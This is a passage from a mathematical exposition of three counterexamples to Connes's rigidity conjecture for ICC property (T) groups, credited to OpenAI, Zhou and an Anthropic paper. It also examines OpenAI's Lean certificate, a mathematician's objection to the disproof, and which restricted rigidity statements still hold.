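The origin of Anthropic's pair is less clear. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* is a 12-page paper on Anthropic's website that lists no author, model or date, and cites neither OpenAI nor Zhou. It may have come out of the experiment in which Levent Alpöge got Claude Fable to reproduce about half of OpenAI's ten results, in which case it is later than OpenAI's release. Anthropic has given much more detail about other work, such as a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, for which it named the employee who prompted Claude and the two mathematicians who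 examined the proof, one of them Alpöge, and published transcripts of the model's work.

### A quadratic function of four bits

For a vector v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) of four bits, let

r(v) = v₁v₃ + v₂v₄.

Expanding r(v + w) gives

r(v + w) = r(v) + r(w) + ω(v, w), where ω(v, w) = v₁w₃ + v₃w₁ + v₂w₄ + v₄w₂.

The symplectic group Sp₄(F₂) consists of the 4 × 4 bit matrices s that preserve ω, meaning ω(sv, sw) = ω(v, w) for all v and w. The group has 720 elements.

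These matrices need not preserve r. For example, let s add the third bit to the first. Then

r(sv) = (v₁ + v₃)v₃ + v₂v₄ = r(v) + v₃.

The correction v₃ is linear in v. The correction r(sv) + r(v) is also linear in v for every s in Sp₄(F₂), because r(v) and r(sv) have the same cross terms ω, which cancel in the sum.

One might hope to avoid the corrections by replacing r with r + λ for a suitable linear function λ. If this worked, each of the two constructions would give two isomorphic groups. Anthropic's paper rules it out by a count. Suppose that every s in Sp₄(F₂) preserves f = r + λ. For every vector w, the map v ↦ v + ω(v, w)w belongs to Sp₄(F₂). If w ≠ 0, we can choose v with ω(v, w) = 1, and then

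f(v) = f(v + w) = f(v) + f(w) + 1,

so f(w) = 1. Hence r(w) = 1 + λ(w) for all 15 nonzero vectors w. Now count the zeros on both sides.

- r(w) = 1 when one of the products w₁w₃ and w₂w₄ is 1 and the other is 0. This happens for 6 vectors, so r is zero at the other 9 nonzero vectors.
- 1 + λ is zero at 8 nonzero vectors if λ ≠ 0, and at none if λ = 0.

Since 9 is neither 8 nor 0, there is no such λ.

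Two bits would not be enough. The function v₁v₂ + v₁ + v₂ is 1 at all three nonzero pairs of bits, so every invertible 2 × 2 matrix preserves it.

### Zhou's construction: one abelian group, two actions

OpenAI keeps the acting group and changes the abelian group. Zhou keeps both groups and changes the action. The acting group is

H = SL₃(F₂[t]) × Sp₄(F₂).

Let V₃ = F₂[t]³, and let B₃ be the group of symmetric tables in V₃ ⊗ V₃, built like B in OpenAI's construction. Write L for the 16 linear functions on F₂⁴. The abelian group is

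D′ = (V₃ ⊗ L) ⊕ B₃.

V₃ ⊗ L amounts to four copies of V₃, and every nonzero element of D′ has order 2.

The two actions are easiest to see on the dual of D′. Its points are pairs (z, y), where z is a linear map from V₃ to F₂⁴ and y is a quadratic function on V₃ with no constant term. Under Haar measure, all the bits of z and y are independent fair coin tosses.

In the first action, a matrix h in SL₃(F₂[t]) changes the inputs of both functions, replacing z(x) and y(x) by z(h⁻¹x) and y(h⁻¹x). A matrix s in Sp₄(F₂) changes only the outputs of z:

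(z, y) ↦ (sz, y).

To get the second action, Zhou changes coordinates by the quadratic shear

F(z, y) = (z, y + r(z)),

where r(z) is the function x ↦ r(z(x)). This is a quadratic function on V₃, so the right side is again a point of the dual. F is its own inverse. It preserves Haar measure for the same reason as adding a carry does. But F is not an automorphism of the dual group, since r(z + z′) usually differs from r(z) + r(z′).

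The second action consists of applying F, then the first action, then F again. For SL₃(F₂[t]) nothing changes, because F works with the outputs of z and h works with the inputs. For s in Sp₄(F₂) the result is

(z, y) ↦ (sz, y + r(z) + r(sz)).

Since r(v) + r(sv) is linear in v, the extra term r(z) + r(sz) is linear in z, so the second action is also by automorphisms, although F is not an automorphism. For example, when s adds the third bit to the first, the extra term is the third of the four functions that make up z.

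Let G₁ and G₂ be the semidirect products D′ ⋊ H for the two actions. F is a measure-preserving bijection that turns one action on the dual into the other, so L(G₁) ≅ L(G₂) by the same criterion as for Λ and Γ₀.

On D′ itself, the difference appears in the squares x ⊗ x. In G₁, Sp₄(F₂) fixes every element of B₃. In G₂, the matrix s from the example sends x ⊗ x to x ⊗ x + x ⊗ λ₃, where λ₃ is the function v ↦ v₃.

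For x ≠ 0, the isomorphism of algebras sends x ⊗ x to a sum of 16 elements of G₂ with coefficients ¼ or −¼, because the function (−1)^{r(v)} on F₂⁴ is a combination of all 16 characters with these coefficients.

### How to tell G₁ and G₂ apart

Both groups contain SL₃(F₂[t]), which has elements of order 4, and their abelian parts are the same group D′, so elements of order 4 don't help tell the groups apart. Zhou instead looks at how Sp₄(F₂) acts on D′.

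An action on D′ is semisimple if every invariant subgroup of D′ (one that the action maps to itself) has an invariant complement. The first action of Sp₄(F₂) is semisimple because it makes D′ a direct sum of copies of L and groups of order 2, none of which has a proper nonzero invariant subgroup. For L, this holds because Sp₄(F₂) can move any nonzero element to any other.

The second action is not semisimple. Consider the 32 elements

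e₁ ⊗ λ and e₁ ⊗ λ + e₁ ⊗ e₁,

with λ in L. They form a subgroup of D′ that Sp₄(F₂) maps to itself, and it acts on them in the same way as on the 32 functions λ and r + λ on F₂⁴. The 16 functions λ form an invariant subgroup. An invariant complement would have two elements, 0 and some r + λ, so Sp₄(F₂) would have to preserve this r + λ. The count rules this out. (Zhou proves it in a different way, from the fact that Sp₄(F₂) can move any nonzero vector to any other.)

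This distinction has to hold under any isomorphism from G₁ to G₂, even one that doesn't preserve how the groups were built. Zhou shows that D′ is the largest normal subgroup in which every non-identity element has order 2, so any isomorphism maps D′ to D′ and induces an automorphism of the quotient H. The largest finite normal subgroup of H is Sp₄(F₂), so this automorphism maps Sp₄(F₂) to itself.

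The isomorphism thus turns the first action of Sp₄(F₂) on D′ into the second, up to an automorphism of Sp₄(F₂). Such an automorphism only relabels the matrices, so the same subgroups of D′ stay invariant and a semisimple action stays semisimple. Since only one of the two actions is semisimple, G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic.

### The two conditions for G₁ and G₂

Zhou first proves property (T) for the subgroup D′ ⋊ SL₃(F₂[t]), which is the same group in both cases because the two actions agree on SL₃(F₂[t]). This subgroup has index 720 in both G₁ and G₂, so they also have property (T).

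SL₃(F₂[t]) has property (T) by Shalom's 2006 theorem, because F₂[t] has Krull dimension 1. For D′, Zhou applies the earlier estimate with the constant 1/12 to y. The same estimate applies to the four components of z, because a linear function of bits is also quadratic.

The five test elements are therefore e₁ ⊗ e₁ and the four elements e₁ ⊗ λ, one for each coordinate function λ. Suppose SL₃(F₂[t]) fixes a unit vector that is orthogonal to every vector D′ fixes. The five elements move this vector by distances whose squares add up to at least 4/12, so one of them moves it by at least √(1/15), or about 0.26.

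G₁ and G₂ are ICC, although H is not. A nonidentity element s of the finite factor Sp₄(F₂) commutes with all of SL₃(F₂[t]), so it has at most 720 conjugates in H. It has infinitely many in G₁ and G₂ because s moves some λ in L. Conjugating s by x ⊗ λ multiplies it by x ⊗ (λ − sλ), and different vectors x in V₃ give different conjugates. Elements with a nontrivial SL₃(F₂[t]) part have infinitely many conjugates because SL₃(F₂[t]) is ICC, and nonzero elements of D′ have infinite orbits for much the same reason as in Λ.

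### Anthropic's construction: half-integer translations

Anthropic's first group is

S₀ = Z⁴ ⋊ Sp₄(Z).

Sp₄(Z) is the group of 4 × 4 integer matrices that preserve the form

ω(u, v) = u₁v₃ + u₂v₄ − u₃v₁ − u₄v₂,

which agrees modulo 2 with the earlier ω. One can picture S₀ as the group of all maps x ↦ gx + b of R⁴ with g in Sp₄(Z) and b in Z⁴.

The second group has the same matrices but shifts some of the translations by half-integers. The shift depends on a vector W(g) from the classical theory of theta functions. The paper defines W(g) through 2 × 2 blocks of g, which amounts to applying r(v) = v₁v₃ + v₂v₄ to each of the four rows of g:

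W(g) = (r(row 1), r(row 2), r(row 3), r(row 4)).

For example, g = I + E₁₃ has first row (1, 0, 1, 0), and its other rows are unit vectors, so W(g) = (1, 0, 0, 0). The second group is

S_τ = {x ↦ gx + b : g in Sp₄(Z), b in ½W(g) + Z⁴}.

For this g, the first coordinate of b must be a half-integer, such as ½ or 3/2, and the others must be integers. If all entries of W(g) are even, the allowed translations are the same as in S₀.

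To see that S_τ is a group, we again use the corrections to r. Modulo 2,

r(gᵀv) = r(v) + ⟨W(g), v⟩,

where gᵀ is the transpose of g and ⟨ , ⟩ is the ordinary inner product. So W(g) records the linear correction for gᵀ. Applying this rule first to g and then to h gives

W(gh) ≡ W(g) + gW(h) modulo 2,

and this is exactly what we need for the composition of two maps in S_τ to belong to S_τ.

The maps in S_τ with g = I are the integer translations, so S_τ contains Z⁴ as a normal subgroup with quotient Sp₄(Z). Choose the map x ↦ gx + ½W(g) for each g. These maps don't form a subgroup, because composing the map for g with the map for h gives the map for gh followed by translation by

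τ(g, h) = ½(W(g) + gW(h) − W(gh)).

This vector always has integer entries. (Here τ no longer denotes the trace.) Let g = I + E₁₃, and let J be the matrix that sends (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) to (v₃, v₄, −v₁, −v₂). Then W(J) = 0 and W(gJ) = (−1, 0, 0, 0), so τ(g, J) = (1, 0, 0, 0).

τ depends on which map is chosen for each g. The class of τ consists of all the functions that these choices can produce, and it is zero if some choice makes the error vanish. In that case the chosen maps form a copy of Sp₄(Z) inside S_τ, and S_τ splits as a semidirect product like S₀.

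### Why S_τ does not split

Suppose that S_τ did contain such a copy of Sp₄(Z), with one map x ↦ gx + c(g) for each g. Since W(−I) = 0, the map for −I has the form

x ↦ m − x

with m in Z⁴. It has exactly one fixed point, m/2. As −I commutes with every g, all the maps in the copy commute with x ↦ m − x, so they must fix m/2 too. Hence c(g) = ½(m − gm), and comparing this with the definition of S_τ gives

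W(g) ≡ m + gm modulo 2 for every g.

Together with the correction rule, this means that r(v) + ⟨m, v⟩ is the same modulo 2 at v and at gᵀv, for every g in Sp₄(Z). The count of zeros shows that no such m exists, so S_τ doesn't split.

Anthropic's paper gives a longer argument. It uses a theorem of Margulis on higher-rank lattices to prove that the cohomology group H¹(Sp₄(Z), Z⁴) is zero, and then uses an exact sequence to transfer the result of the count to τ. The fixed point of x ↦ m − x makes both steps unnecessary.

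The proof that S₀ and S_τ are not isomorphic also requires checking that any isomorphism maps the translations Z⁴ in one group to those in the other. Each group has a largest amenable normal subgroup, which consists of the maps x ↦ x + b and x ↦ b − x with b in Z⁴. The squares of its elements are the translations by vectors in 2Z⁴, and Z⁴ consists of the elements of this subgroup that commute with all these squares. This description of Z⁴ uses only the group structure, so an isomorphism from S₀ to S_τ would carry Z⁴ to Z⁴ and the matrices in S₀ to a copy of Sp₄(Z) of the kind just ruled out.

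### Removing the twist from the algebra

The algebras of S₀ and S_τ are nevertheless isomorphic, because a von Neumann algebra contains square roots that the group lacks. The paper mentions a simple case of this, which is easiest to follow with Z and Z × Z/2Z. Z contains the even integers with quotient Z/2Z, but it is not the direct product of the two, because no integer has order 2. In L(Z), we can treat λ(2) as the function e^{2πiθ} on the circle, with 0 ≤ θ < 1, which has the measurable square root e^{πiθ}. Dividing λ(1) by this root gives a unitary of order 2, which together with λ(2) generates a copy of Z × Z/2Z in L(Z).

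For S₀ and S_τ, the dual of Z⁴ is the four-dimensional torus, whose points x have four coordinates between 0 and 1, added modulo 1. Translation by n becomes the function e^{2πi⟨n, x⟩}, and g⁻¹ moves x to gᵀx modulo 1. L(S₀) is the ordinary crossed product of the torus with Sp₄(Z). In L(S_τ), the unitaries v_g for the chosen maps satisfy a twisted rule:

v_g v_h = e^{2πi⟨τ(g,h), x⟩} v_{gh}.

To find unitaries in L(S₀) that satisfy this rule, we multiply the unitary for each g by a function Ψ_g on the torus with absolute value 1. We need

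Ψ_g(x) Ψ_h(g⁻¹x) = e^{2πi⟨τ(g,h), x⟩} Ψ_{gh}(x).

Because τ is half of an expression in W, the obvious candidate is e^{πi⟨W(g), x⟩}, which works on R⁴ but not on the torus. On the torus, gᵀx usually has coordinates outside the range from 0 to 1, so one must bring it back by adding an integer vector κ = κ(g, x), which the paper calls the carry cocycle. Adding κ can change the sign of the candidate for h, and the equation then fails by the factor (−1)^{⟨W(h), κ⟩}.

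The paper corrects the sign with two further terms:

Ψ_g(x) = exp(πi[⟨W(g), x⟩ + r(κ) + ω(κ, gᵀx)]).

The term r(κ) cancels the unwanted sign by the correction rule for r, but it introduces another sign that depends on ω applied to the carries for g and h. The last term cancels this second sign, so the equation holds exactly at every point of the torus.

For g = I + E₁₃, the map gᵀ adds x₁ to x₃. There is a carry only when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, and the formula gives

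- Ψ_g(x) = e^{πix₁} if x₁ + x₃ < 1,
- Ψ_g(x) = e^{2πix₁} if x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1.

The functions Ψ_g jump where a carry begins, but they are bounded and measurable, so they belong to L(Z⁴), which both algebras contain. The twisted unitaries Ψ_g λ(g), together with L(Z⁴), generate all of L(S₀), so L(S₀) ≅ L(S_τ).

The two conditions are easier to check here than for the other counterexamples. S₀ is a standard example of a group with property (T), given in the textbook by Bekka, de la Harpe and Valette. The maps g in S₀ for which every entry of W(g) is even form a subgroup of index 10 in both S₀ and S_τ, so S_τ also has property (T).

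As with Zhou's groups, the acting group is not ICC, because −I commutes with every matrix. But S₀ and S_τ are ICC. Conjugating x ↦ b − x by translation by n gives x ↦ b + 2n − x, so the map has infinitely many conjugates in both groups. The other nontrivial classes are infinite because a matrix other than I and −I has infinitely many conjugates in Sp₄(Z), and a nonzero integer vector has an infinite orbit.

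### The three constructions compared

| | OpenAI | Zhou | Anthropic's paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | Λ, Γ₀, Γ₁, Γ₂, … | G₁, G₂ | S₀, S_τ |
| Held fixed | The acting group K and its action on a probability space | The abelian group D′ and the acting group H | The normal subgroup Z⁴, the quotient Sp₄(Z) and its action on Z⁴ |
| What changes | The addition on the probability space, and so the abelian group | The action of H on D′ | Whether the extension splits |
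| What matches the algebras | A bijection that turns one addition into addition with a carry | The quadratic shear F | The functions Ψ_g |
| What tells the groups apart | Elements of order 4, and finite orbits for the Γₙ | Whether the action of Sp₄(F₂) on D′ is semisimple | Whether the group contains a complementary copy of Sp₄(Z) |
| Proof of property (T) | New estimate with constant 1/7 | New estimate with constant 1/12 | Already known for S₀ |
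| Number of groups | Countably many | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's and Zhou's isomorphisms fix the operators of the acting group and mix the elements of the abelian group. Anthropic's instead fixes every element of Z⁴ and multiplies the operators for Sp₄(Z) by functions. Zhou's construction may be close to the second route sketched in OpenAI's reconstruction. Both use symplectic groups over the field with two elements.

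S₀ is also a much more familiar group than the others, and it shows that W*-superrigidity can fail even for a group that was not designed as a counterexample.

Anthropic's paper also proposes some variants. One replaces Sp₄(Z) with Sp₂ₘ(Z), which acts on Z²ᵐ, for any m ≥ 2. Another uses k copies of Z⁴, with Sp₄(Z) acting on all of them at once, and shifts the translations in some or all of the copies by ½W(g). According to a closing remark, shifting only the first of two copies gives a different group from shifting both.

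That remark is wrong. The map (x, y) ↦ (x, x + y) of R⁴ × R⁴ commutes with Sp₄(Z), preserves the integer vectors, and sends the shift (½W(g), 0) to (½W(g), ½W(g)), so conjugating by this map carries the first group onto the second. Similar maps relate any two nonzero choices of shifts for larger k, so each k gives only one split group and one non-split group. Adding more copies of Z⁴ in this way therefore does not produce a third group with the same algebra, but the mistake does not affect the proof for S₀ and S_τ.

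## The machine-checked proof and the objection to it

OpenAI published the disproof as a written proof and a Lean certificate. In *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI on 4 August 2026, 梦晨 (Mengchen, 2026) reported that J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas had rejected the disproof. According to Nielsen, one of the two groups is not ICC and lacks property (T), so the conjecture remains open. Nielsen is wrong, because both groups are ICC and have property (T), and the conjecture is disproved.

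### The Lean file

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's repository, openai/ten-proofs, is available under the Apache 2.0 licence and lists a "sorry" count of zero. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, so a count of zero means that no step is left unproved.

The file for Connes's conjecture, ConnesRigidity.lean, has about 37,000 lines, while the written proof takes fewer than 20 pages. This is partly because a written proof can cite a theorem such as Ershov and Jaikin-Zapirain's, while a Lean file has to prove it, import a proof from a library, or list it explicitly as an assumption.

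Nielsen located the main steps in the file, and Mengchen gives the line numbers:

| Line | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 13,700 | The group with zero cocycle |
| 14,069 | The twisted group |
| 31,430 to 31,610 | The lemmas that prove the ICC condition |
| 36,712 | The isomorphism between the two algebras |
| 36,954 | The main theorem |

A cocycle is a correction term in a group law, such as the carry in binary addition. The group with zero cocycle therefore seems to be Λ, whose abelian part adds without a carry, and the twisted group seems to be Γ₀.

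According to Mengchen, the file constructs two non-isomorphic groups with the same algebra and proves that both are ICC and have property (T), which is enough to refute the conjecture. Mengchen does not mention the infinite family. If the file does not include it, the answer to Popa's finite-to-one question depends on the written proof alone.

### What Lean guarantees

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. In his talk *Lean*, the language's creator, de Moura, uses odd numbers as an example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so giving k = 1 proves that 3 is odd. If someone gives k = 2 instead, the kernel rejects the proof, because 2·2 + 1 is 5.

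It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, since one only has to trust the kernel. De Moura adds that there are several independent kernels, and that one can export a proof and check it again with another.

The kernel does not check that a definition of "odd" matches the word's usual meaning. If someone defined n to be odd when n = 2k for some integer k, the kernel would accept a proof that 4 is odd. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement.

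A reader should also check the axioms, because a file without "sorry" could still include the result as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page about the formal version of a different disproof, shows that the command lists only Lean's three standard axioms for that theorem, which concern equivalent propositions, choice and quotients.

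The same page describes a tool called Comparator. The user states the theorem in a separate file, using only definitions from Lean's main mathematical library. Comparator then checks that the long proof proves exactly this statement from the standard axioms. With such a file for Connes's conjecture, a specialist would need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it.

Lean itself can also contain errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. OpenAI's file dates from before the fix, so it was presumably checked with an affected version. An ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident, and checking the file again with a corrected version would show whether this one does.

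### Which definitions matter

The main theorem, as Mengchen describes it, has this form: there are groups G and H such that

- G and H are ICC and have property (T),
- L(G) is isomorphic to L(H),
- G is not isomorphic to H.

Since the theorem asserts that such groups exist, an overly strict definition of ICC or property (T) would only make it harder to prove. An overly loose definition could turn one of the easy examples from earlier sections into a false counterexample.

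If the file's definition of ICC required only that infinitely many elements of a group have infinitely many conjugates, the direct products Z/4Z × K and (Z/2Z × Z/2Z) × K would pass as a counterexample, although neither is ICC.

The definition of property (T) must cover representations on infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces. In a finite-dimensional space, a sequence of unit vectors that the group moves less and less has a limit point, which the group fixes. If the definition covered only finite-dimensional representations, every group would therefore have property (T), including Z and the wreath products. Restricting the definition to separable Hilbert spaces does not change which countable groups have property (T), because a sequence of almost invariant vectors lies in a separable subrepresentation.

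L(G) must be the weak closure of the group algebra, not, for example, the algebra of all bounded operators on ℓ²(G), which is the same for every countably infinite group. The isomorphism between L(G) and L(H) must preserve sums, products and adjoints. Its definition doesn't need a separate condition about weak limits, since any such isomorphism between von Neumann algebras preserves them for bounded families of operators.

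For the claim that G and H are not isomorphic, the dangerous mistake would be to define group isomorphism too strictly. If the definition only allowed isomorphisms that map K to K, for instance, the theorem would not rule out other isomorphisms between G and H.

Nielsen is right that the kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Mengchen reports that Nielsen cites an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including vacuous theorems and unsound axioms, all of which had passed the machine check. But this doesn't show that OpenAI's theorem has such a defect.

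### Nielsen's objection and the actual groups

The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the phrase "two independent paths to failure" from Nielsen's abstract. Judging by Mengchen's account, these are that the group with zero cocycle is not ICC and that it lacks property (T). Nielsen says this group has central elements.

Λ has no central element other than the identity, because only I is central in K and every nonzero element of D has an infinite orbit under K. Such an element would indeed violate the ICC condition, since its only conjugate would be itself.

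The direct product D × K, however, has both defects that Nielsen describes. Every element of D is central in it, so it isn't ICC. It also lacks property (T), because D is an infinite abelian quotient of it. Nielsen may have confused Λ with this group. When an abelian group A is central in a larger group with quotient K, a zero cocycle means the larger group is the direct product A × K. In OpenAI's construction, the carry affects only addition inside the abelian group. Removing it turns E₀ into D, but K still acts on D.

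The simplest way for a group to lack property (T) is to have an infinite abelian quotient, and one can also check directly whether Λ has one. Let φ be a homomorphism from Λ to an abelian group. Conjugate elements have the same image under φ, and K can move any primitive vector to any other.

- φ therefore has the same value c at (x, 0) for every primitive x. Since e₁, e₂ and e₁ + e₂ are all primitive, c = c + c, and so c = 0.
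- φ also has the same value d at (0, x ⊗ x) for every primitive x. The square of e₁ + e₂ + e₃ is the sum of the squares of the six vectors e₁, e₂, e₃, e₁ + e₂, e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₃. Hence d = 6d. But 2d = 0, because x ⊗ x has order 2, so d = 0.

These elements generate D, so φ is trivial on D. Every abelian quotient of Λ is therefore a quotient of K, and is finite because K has property (T). This excludes only the simplest obstruction to property (T) for Λ, but the estimate with the constant 1/7 proves that Λ has the property.

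The objection would also fail for Γ₀, because the earlier section shows, without using the isomorphism of the algebras, that Γ₀ is ICC and has property (T).

### Nielsen's objection and the Lean file

Mengchen lists three possible explanations for the supposed error. The first, that the Lean definition of property (T) differs from Kazhdan's, is the only one that could make the certificate worthless. Even then, the written proof would not be affected, because it uses the standard definition.

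The list also includes the possible error of proving a condition for part of a group and then claiming it for the whole group. The kernel rules this out because it accepts a lemma about one group in the proof of a theorem about another only if the file also proves the necessary link between them.

The same applies to Nielsen's complaint that the ICC lemmas concern objects obtained by duality and not the original group, so that everything depends on how the two parts of the file fit together. The kernel checks this. Duality is no cause for suspicion either, since E₀ is defined as the dual of C₀.

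The remaining possibility is that the groups in the file differ from the ones in the written proof. This would be a flaw in the documentation, but the conjecture would still be false, because any two non-isomorphic groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra refute it.

Nielsen also wrote Lean proofs of the two objections, which compile in Lean 4.32.2 without errors or any "sorry". These proofs can't contradict OpenAI's theorem. If one file proved that a group is ICC and another proved that the same group is not, with the same definitions and only the standard axioms, then Lean would be inconsistent or one of the files would exploit a bug. Nielsen's proofs are probably about a different group, such as D × K.

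Nielsen did not independently check whether the twisted group is ICC, and concedes that OpenAI's lemmas may prove that it is. This concession is hard to reconcile with the objection. Groups with isomorphic algebras are either both ICC or both not, so if the twisted group is ICC, Nielsen's objection also requires an error in the proof that the algebras are isomorphic. Yet according to Mengchen, Nielsen accepts that the file may prove all its claims correctly.

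### How the objection spread

The Next Web reported the result on 1 August as a disproof with a machine-checkable certificate. Three days later, Mengchen wrote in a headline that a mathematician had rejected it within 24 hours. Mengchen says that ordinary readers can't really follow the proofs and should leave the dispute to the AI and the mathematicians, but ends the article by stating as fact that the conjecture is still open.

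theHigherGeometer's post dates from 13 September, almost six weeks later. It quotes the abstract without any comment and links to the same version of the paper as Mengchen's article. OpenAI does not seem to have replied to Nielsen in public, and neither do specialists in operator algebras or Lean. Zhou's paper contradicts the objection without mentioning it: Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as an infinite family of ICC groups with property (T) and isomorphic algebras.

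### Why the other counterexamples matter here

Even if OpenAI's Lean file and Chapter 4 both contained a fatal error, the conjecture would still be false, because Zhou's and Anthropic's groups also refute it. The proofs for those groups do not use Λ or Γ₀.

Nielsen's objection is about the two conditions, which are easy to check for S₀ and S_τ, so Anthropic's pair is especially useful for answering it. The difficult part of *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* is the isomorphism between the algebras, and the objection is not about that part.

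Anthropic's unsigned paper probably comes from the experiment that Levent Alpöge described in a post quoted by Zvi. Alpöge listed the problems that Claude Fable had solved as numbers 4 to 8 of OpenAI's ten, and number 4 is Connes's conjecture. Alpöge also promised to upload the proofs to a file server, and the paper is on Anthropic's file server.

Alpöge also thought that Ehrhart's volume conjecture was the only problem so far for which the two models had found essentially the same argument. Astra's and Fable's disproofs of Connes's conjecture therefore seem to differ, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

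### Mathematicians' assessments

Most of the published reactions are about OpenAI's ten results as a group. Zvi quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called them "a big deal". He also quotes Jared Duker Lichtman, who rejected the claim that this was the most important day in the history of mathematics but saw concrete evidence of rapid progress. Zvi, who is not a mathematician, noted that the Lean certificates did not guarantee that all ten results proved what OpenAI said they did, but he said things looked good so far.

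Henry Yuen, one of the five people who resolved the Connes embedding problem, wrote about OpenAI's chapter on quantum games, a subject Yuen had worked on for years. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because of the Lean certificate, but did not yet understand why anyone would have tried this approach. This difficulty is smaller for the disproof of Connes rigidity, because its idea of putting two additions on one probability space is easy to explain with four points.

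The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Timothy Gowers of Cambridge called the ten results extraordinarily impressive but pointed out that the most famous ones were counterexamples, not proofs of general theorems. The disproof of Connes's conjecture is a counterexample of this kind. It needed only two groups, whereas a proof would have had to cover every ICC group with property (T). Still, a quick calculation isn't enough to verify it, because proving property (T) and matching the algebras take real work.

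The harshest criticism of the release, in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, is about how other chapters credit earlier work.

No operator algebraist seems to have defended the conjecture since the release. On MathWorld, Weisstein now credits OpenAI's AI-generated proof with disproving the conjecture.

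## Which rigidity statements survive

Connes's conjecture is false for ICC groups with property (T) in general, but a similar statement about a smaller class of groups, or with a weaker conclusion, can still be true. The counterexamples don't affect some of these statements but refute others, sometimes after a small change to one of the constructions.

### Lattices in simple Lie groups

The best-known restricted version is for higher-rank lattices, and Zhou attributes it to Cyril Houdayer. Let U₁ and U₂ be connected simple real Lie groups with trivial centre and real rank at least 2, and let Δ₁ be a lattice in U₁ and Δ₂ a lattice in U₂. The conjecture is that if L(Δ₁) ≅ L(Δ₂), then U₁ ≅ U₂.

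The conclusion of Houdayer's version is about the Lie groups, not the lattices. It would imply, for example, that PSL₃(Z) and PSL₅(Z) have different factors, but not that PSL₃(Z) and its finite-index subgroups do. Isomorphic lattices of this kind have isomorphic Lie groups, by the theorems of Mostow and Margulis, so Connes's conjecture for lattices would imply Houdayer's version.

The groups in all three counterexamples have an infinite abelian normal subgroup, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ have none. Let A be an abelian normal subgroup of Δ₁, and let B be the set of points of U₁ that satisfy every polynomial equation that holds on A. Then B is an abelian group that Δ₁ normalises. By Borel's density theorem, a polynomial equation that holds on Δ₁ holds on all of U₁, so U₁ also normalises B. A simple Lie group has no abelian normal subgroup of positive dimension, so B is finite. A finite normal subgroup of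 a connected group is central, and the centre of U₁ is trivial, so B is trivial and therefore A is too.

Each of the three constructions changes how the group is built from its abelian normal subgroup, so none of them can start from Δ₁. This doesn't prove Houdayer's version, and some group that is not a lattice may still have the same factor as PSL₃(Z).

Anthropic's groups S₀ and S_τ are also lattices, but in R⁴ ⋊ Sp₄(R), which is not simple. Both lie in this Lie group because they consist of affine maps of R⁴. So the pair is consistent with the weaker conclusion that the algebra determines the surrounding Lie group, even though the two groups are not isomorphic.

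Houdayer's version may no longer be open. In _C*-algebras constructed using acyclic groups_, Curda, Hua and Slutsky (2026) attribute "both strong rigidity and non-rigidity phenomena" to three recent works that used language models. Two of these, Zhou's paper and OpenAI's *Ten Advances*, contain the non-rigidity results, so the strong rigidity is presumably in the third, a later OpenAI preprint called *The arithmetic category and stable recovery of lattice factors*. Its title suggests a theorem that recovers lattices, or their Lie groups, from their factors.

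### Groups already known to be W*-superrigid

W*-superrigidity is a property of a single group, so the theorems of Ioana, Popa and Vaes and of Chifan, Ioana, Osin and Sun still hold. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras* notes that the known theorems are about groups built like wreath products or amalgams, and that S₀ is not such a group.

An infinite abelian normal subgroup is not enough to make superrigidity fail. The wreath-like products of Chifan, Ioana, Osin and Sun contain a direct sum of copies of an abelian group A, and those with property (T) are superrigid under the conditions given earlier. In an ordinary wreath product with A = Z/4Z, replacing addition modulo 4 by coordinatewise addition in every copy gives a non-isomorphic group with the same von Neumann algebra. But a wreath-like product with property (T) is not a semidirect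 product of the direct sum and the quotient B, so products of chosen representatives of the elements of B involve correction terms in the direct sum. These terms are characters for addition modulo 4 but usually not for coordinatewise addition, so the same replacement need not produce a group. The superrigidity theorem implies that it never produces a non-isomorphic one.

In Anthropic's paper, the correction terms τ can be removed with the functions Ψ_g. According to the paper, this relies essentially on Sp₄(Z) mixing the coordinates of Z⁴ instead of permuting them.

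### Recovering the group up to commensurability

A weaker hope was that L(G) determines an ICC group G with property (T) up to commensurability. Two of the three counterexamples are consistent with this. Anthropic's paper notes that S₀ and S_τ are commensurable. Zhou's groups G₁ and G₂ are also commensurable, because both contain D′ ⋊ SL₃(F₂[t]) as a subgroup of index 720.

OpenAI's pair refutes the weaker statement, because every finite-index subgroup of Γ₀ contains an element of order 4 and Λ has none. The theorem gives infinitely many groups with the factor L(Λ), but they fall into only two commensurability classes because the groups Γₙ are all commensurable with one another.

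Direct products give more classes. For a fixed m, consider the m + 1 groups

Λᵐ⁻ᵏ × Γ₀ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, m.

These groups are ICC and have property (T), and they share one factor because the algebra of a direct product is the tensor product of the algebras. No two are commensurable, which can be seen by doubling the elements of finite order. The nonzero doubles come only from the copies of Γ₀, and the group acts on them by conjugation through k copies of SL₄(F₂[t]). A finite-index subgroup acts through a finite-index subgroup of SL₄(F₂[t])ᵏ. That image still determines k, because by Margulis's normal subgroup theorem it has at most k infinite normal subgroups that commute with one another. So arbitrarily many commensurability classes can share a factor, but these examples do not show that infinitely many can.

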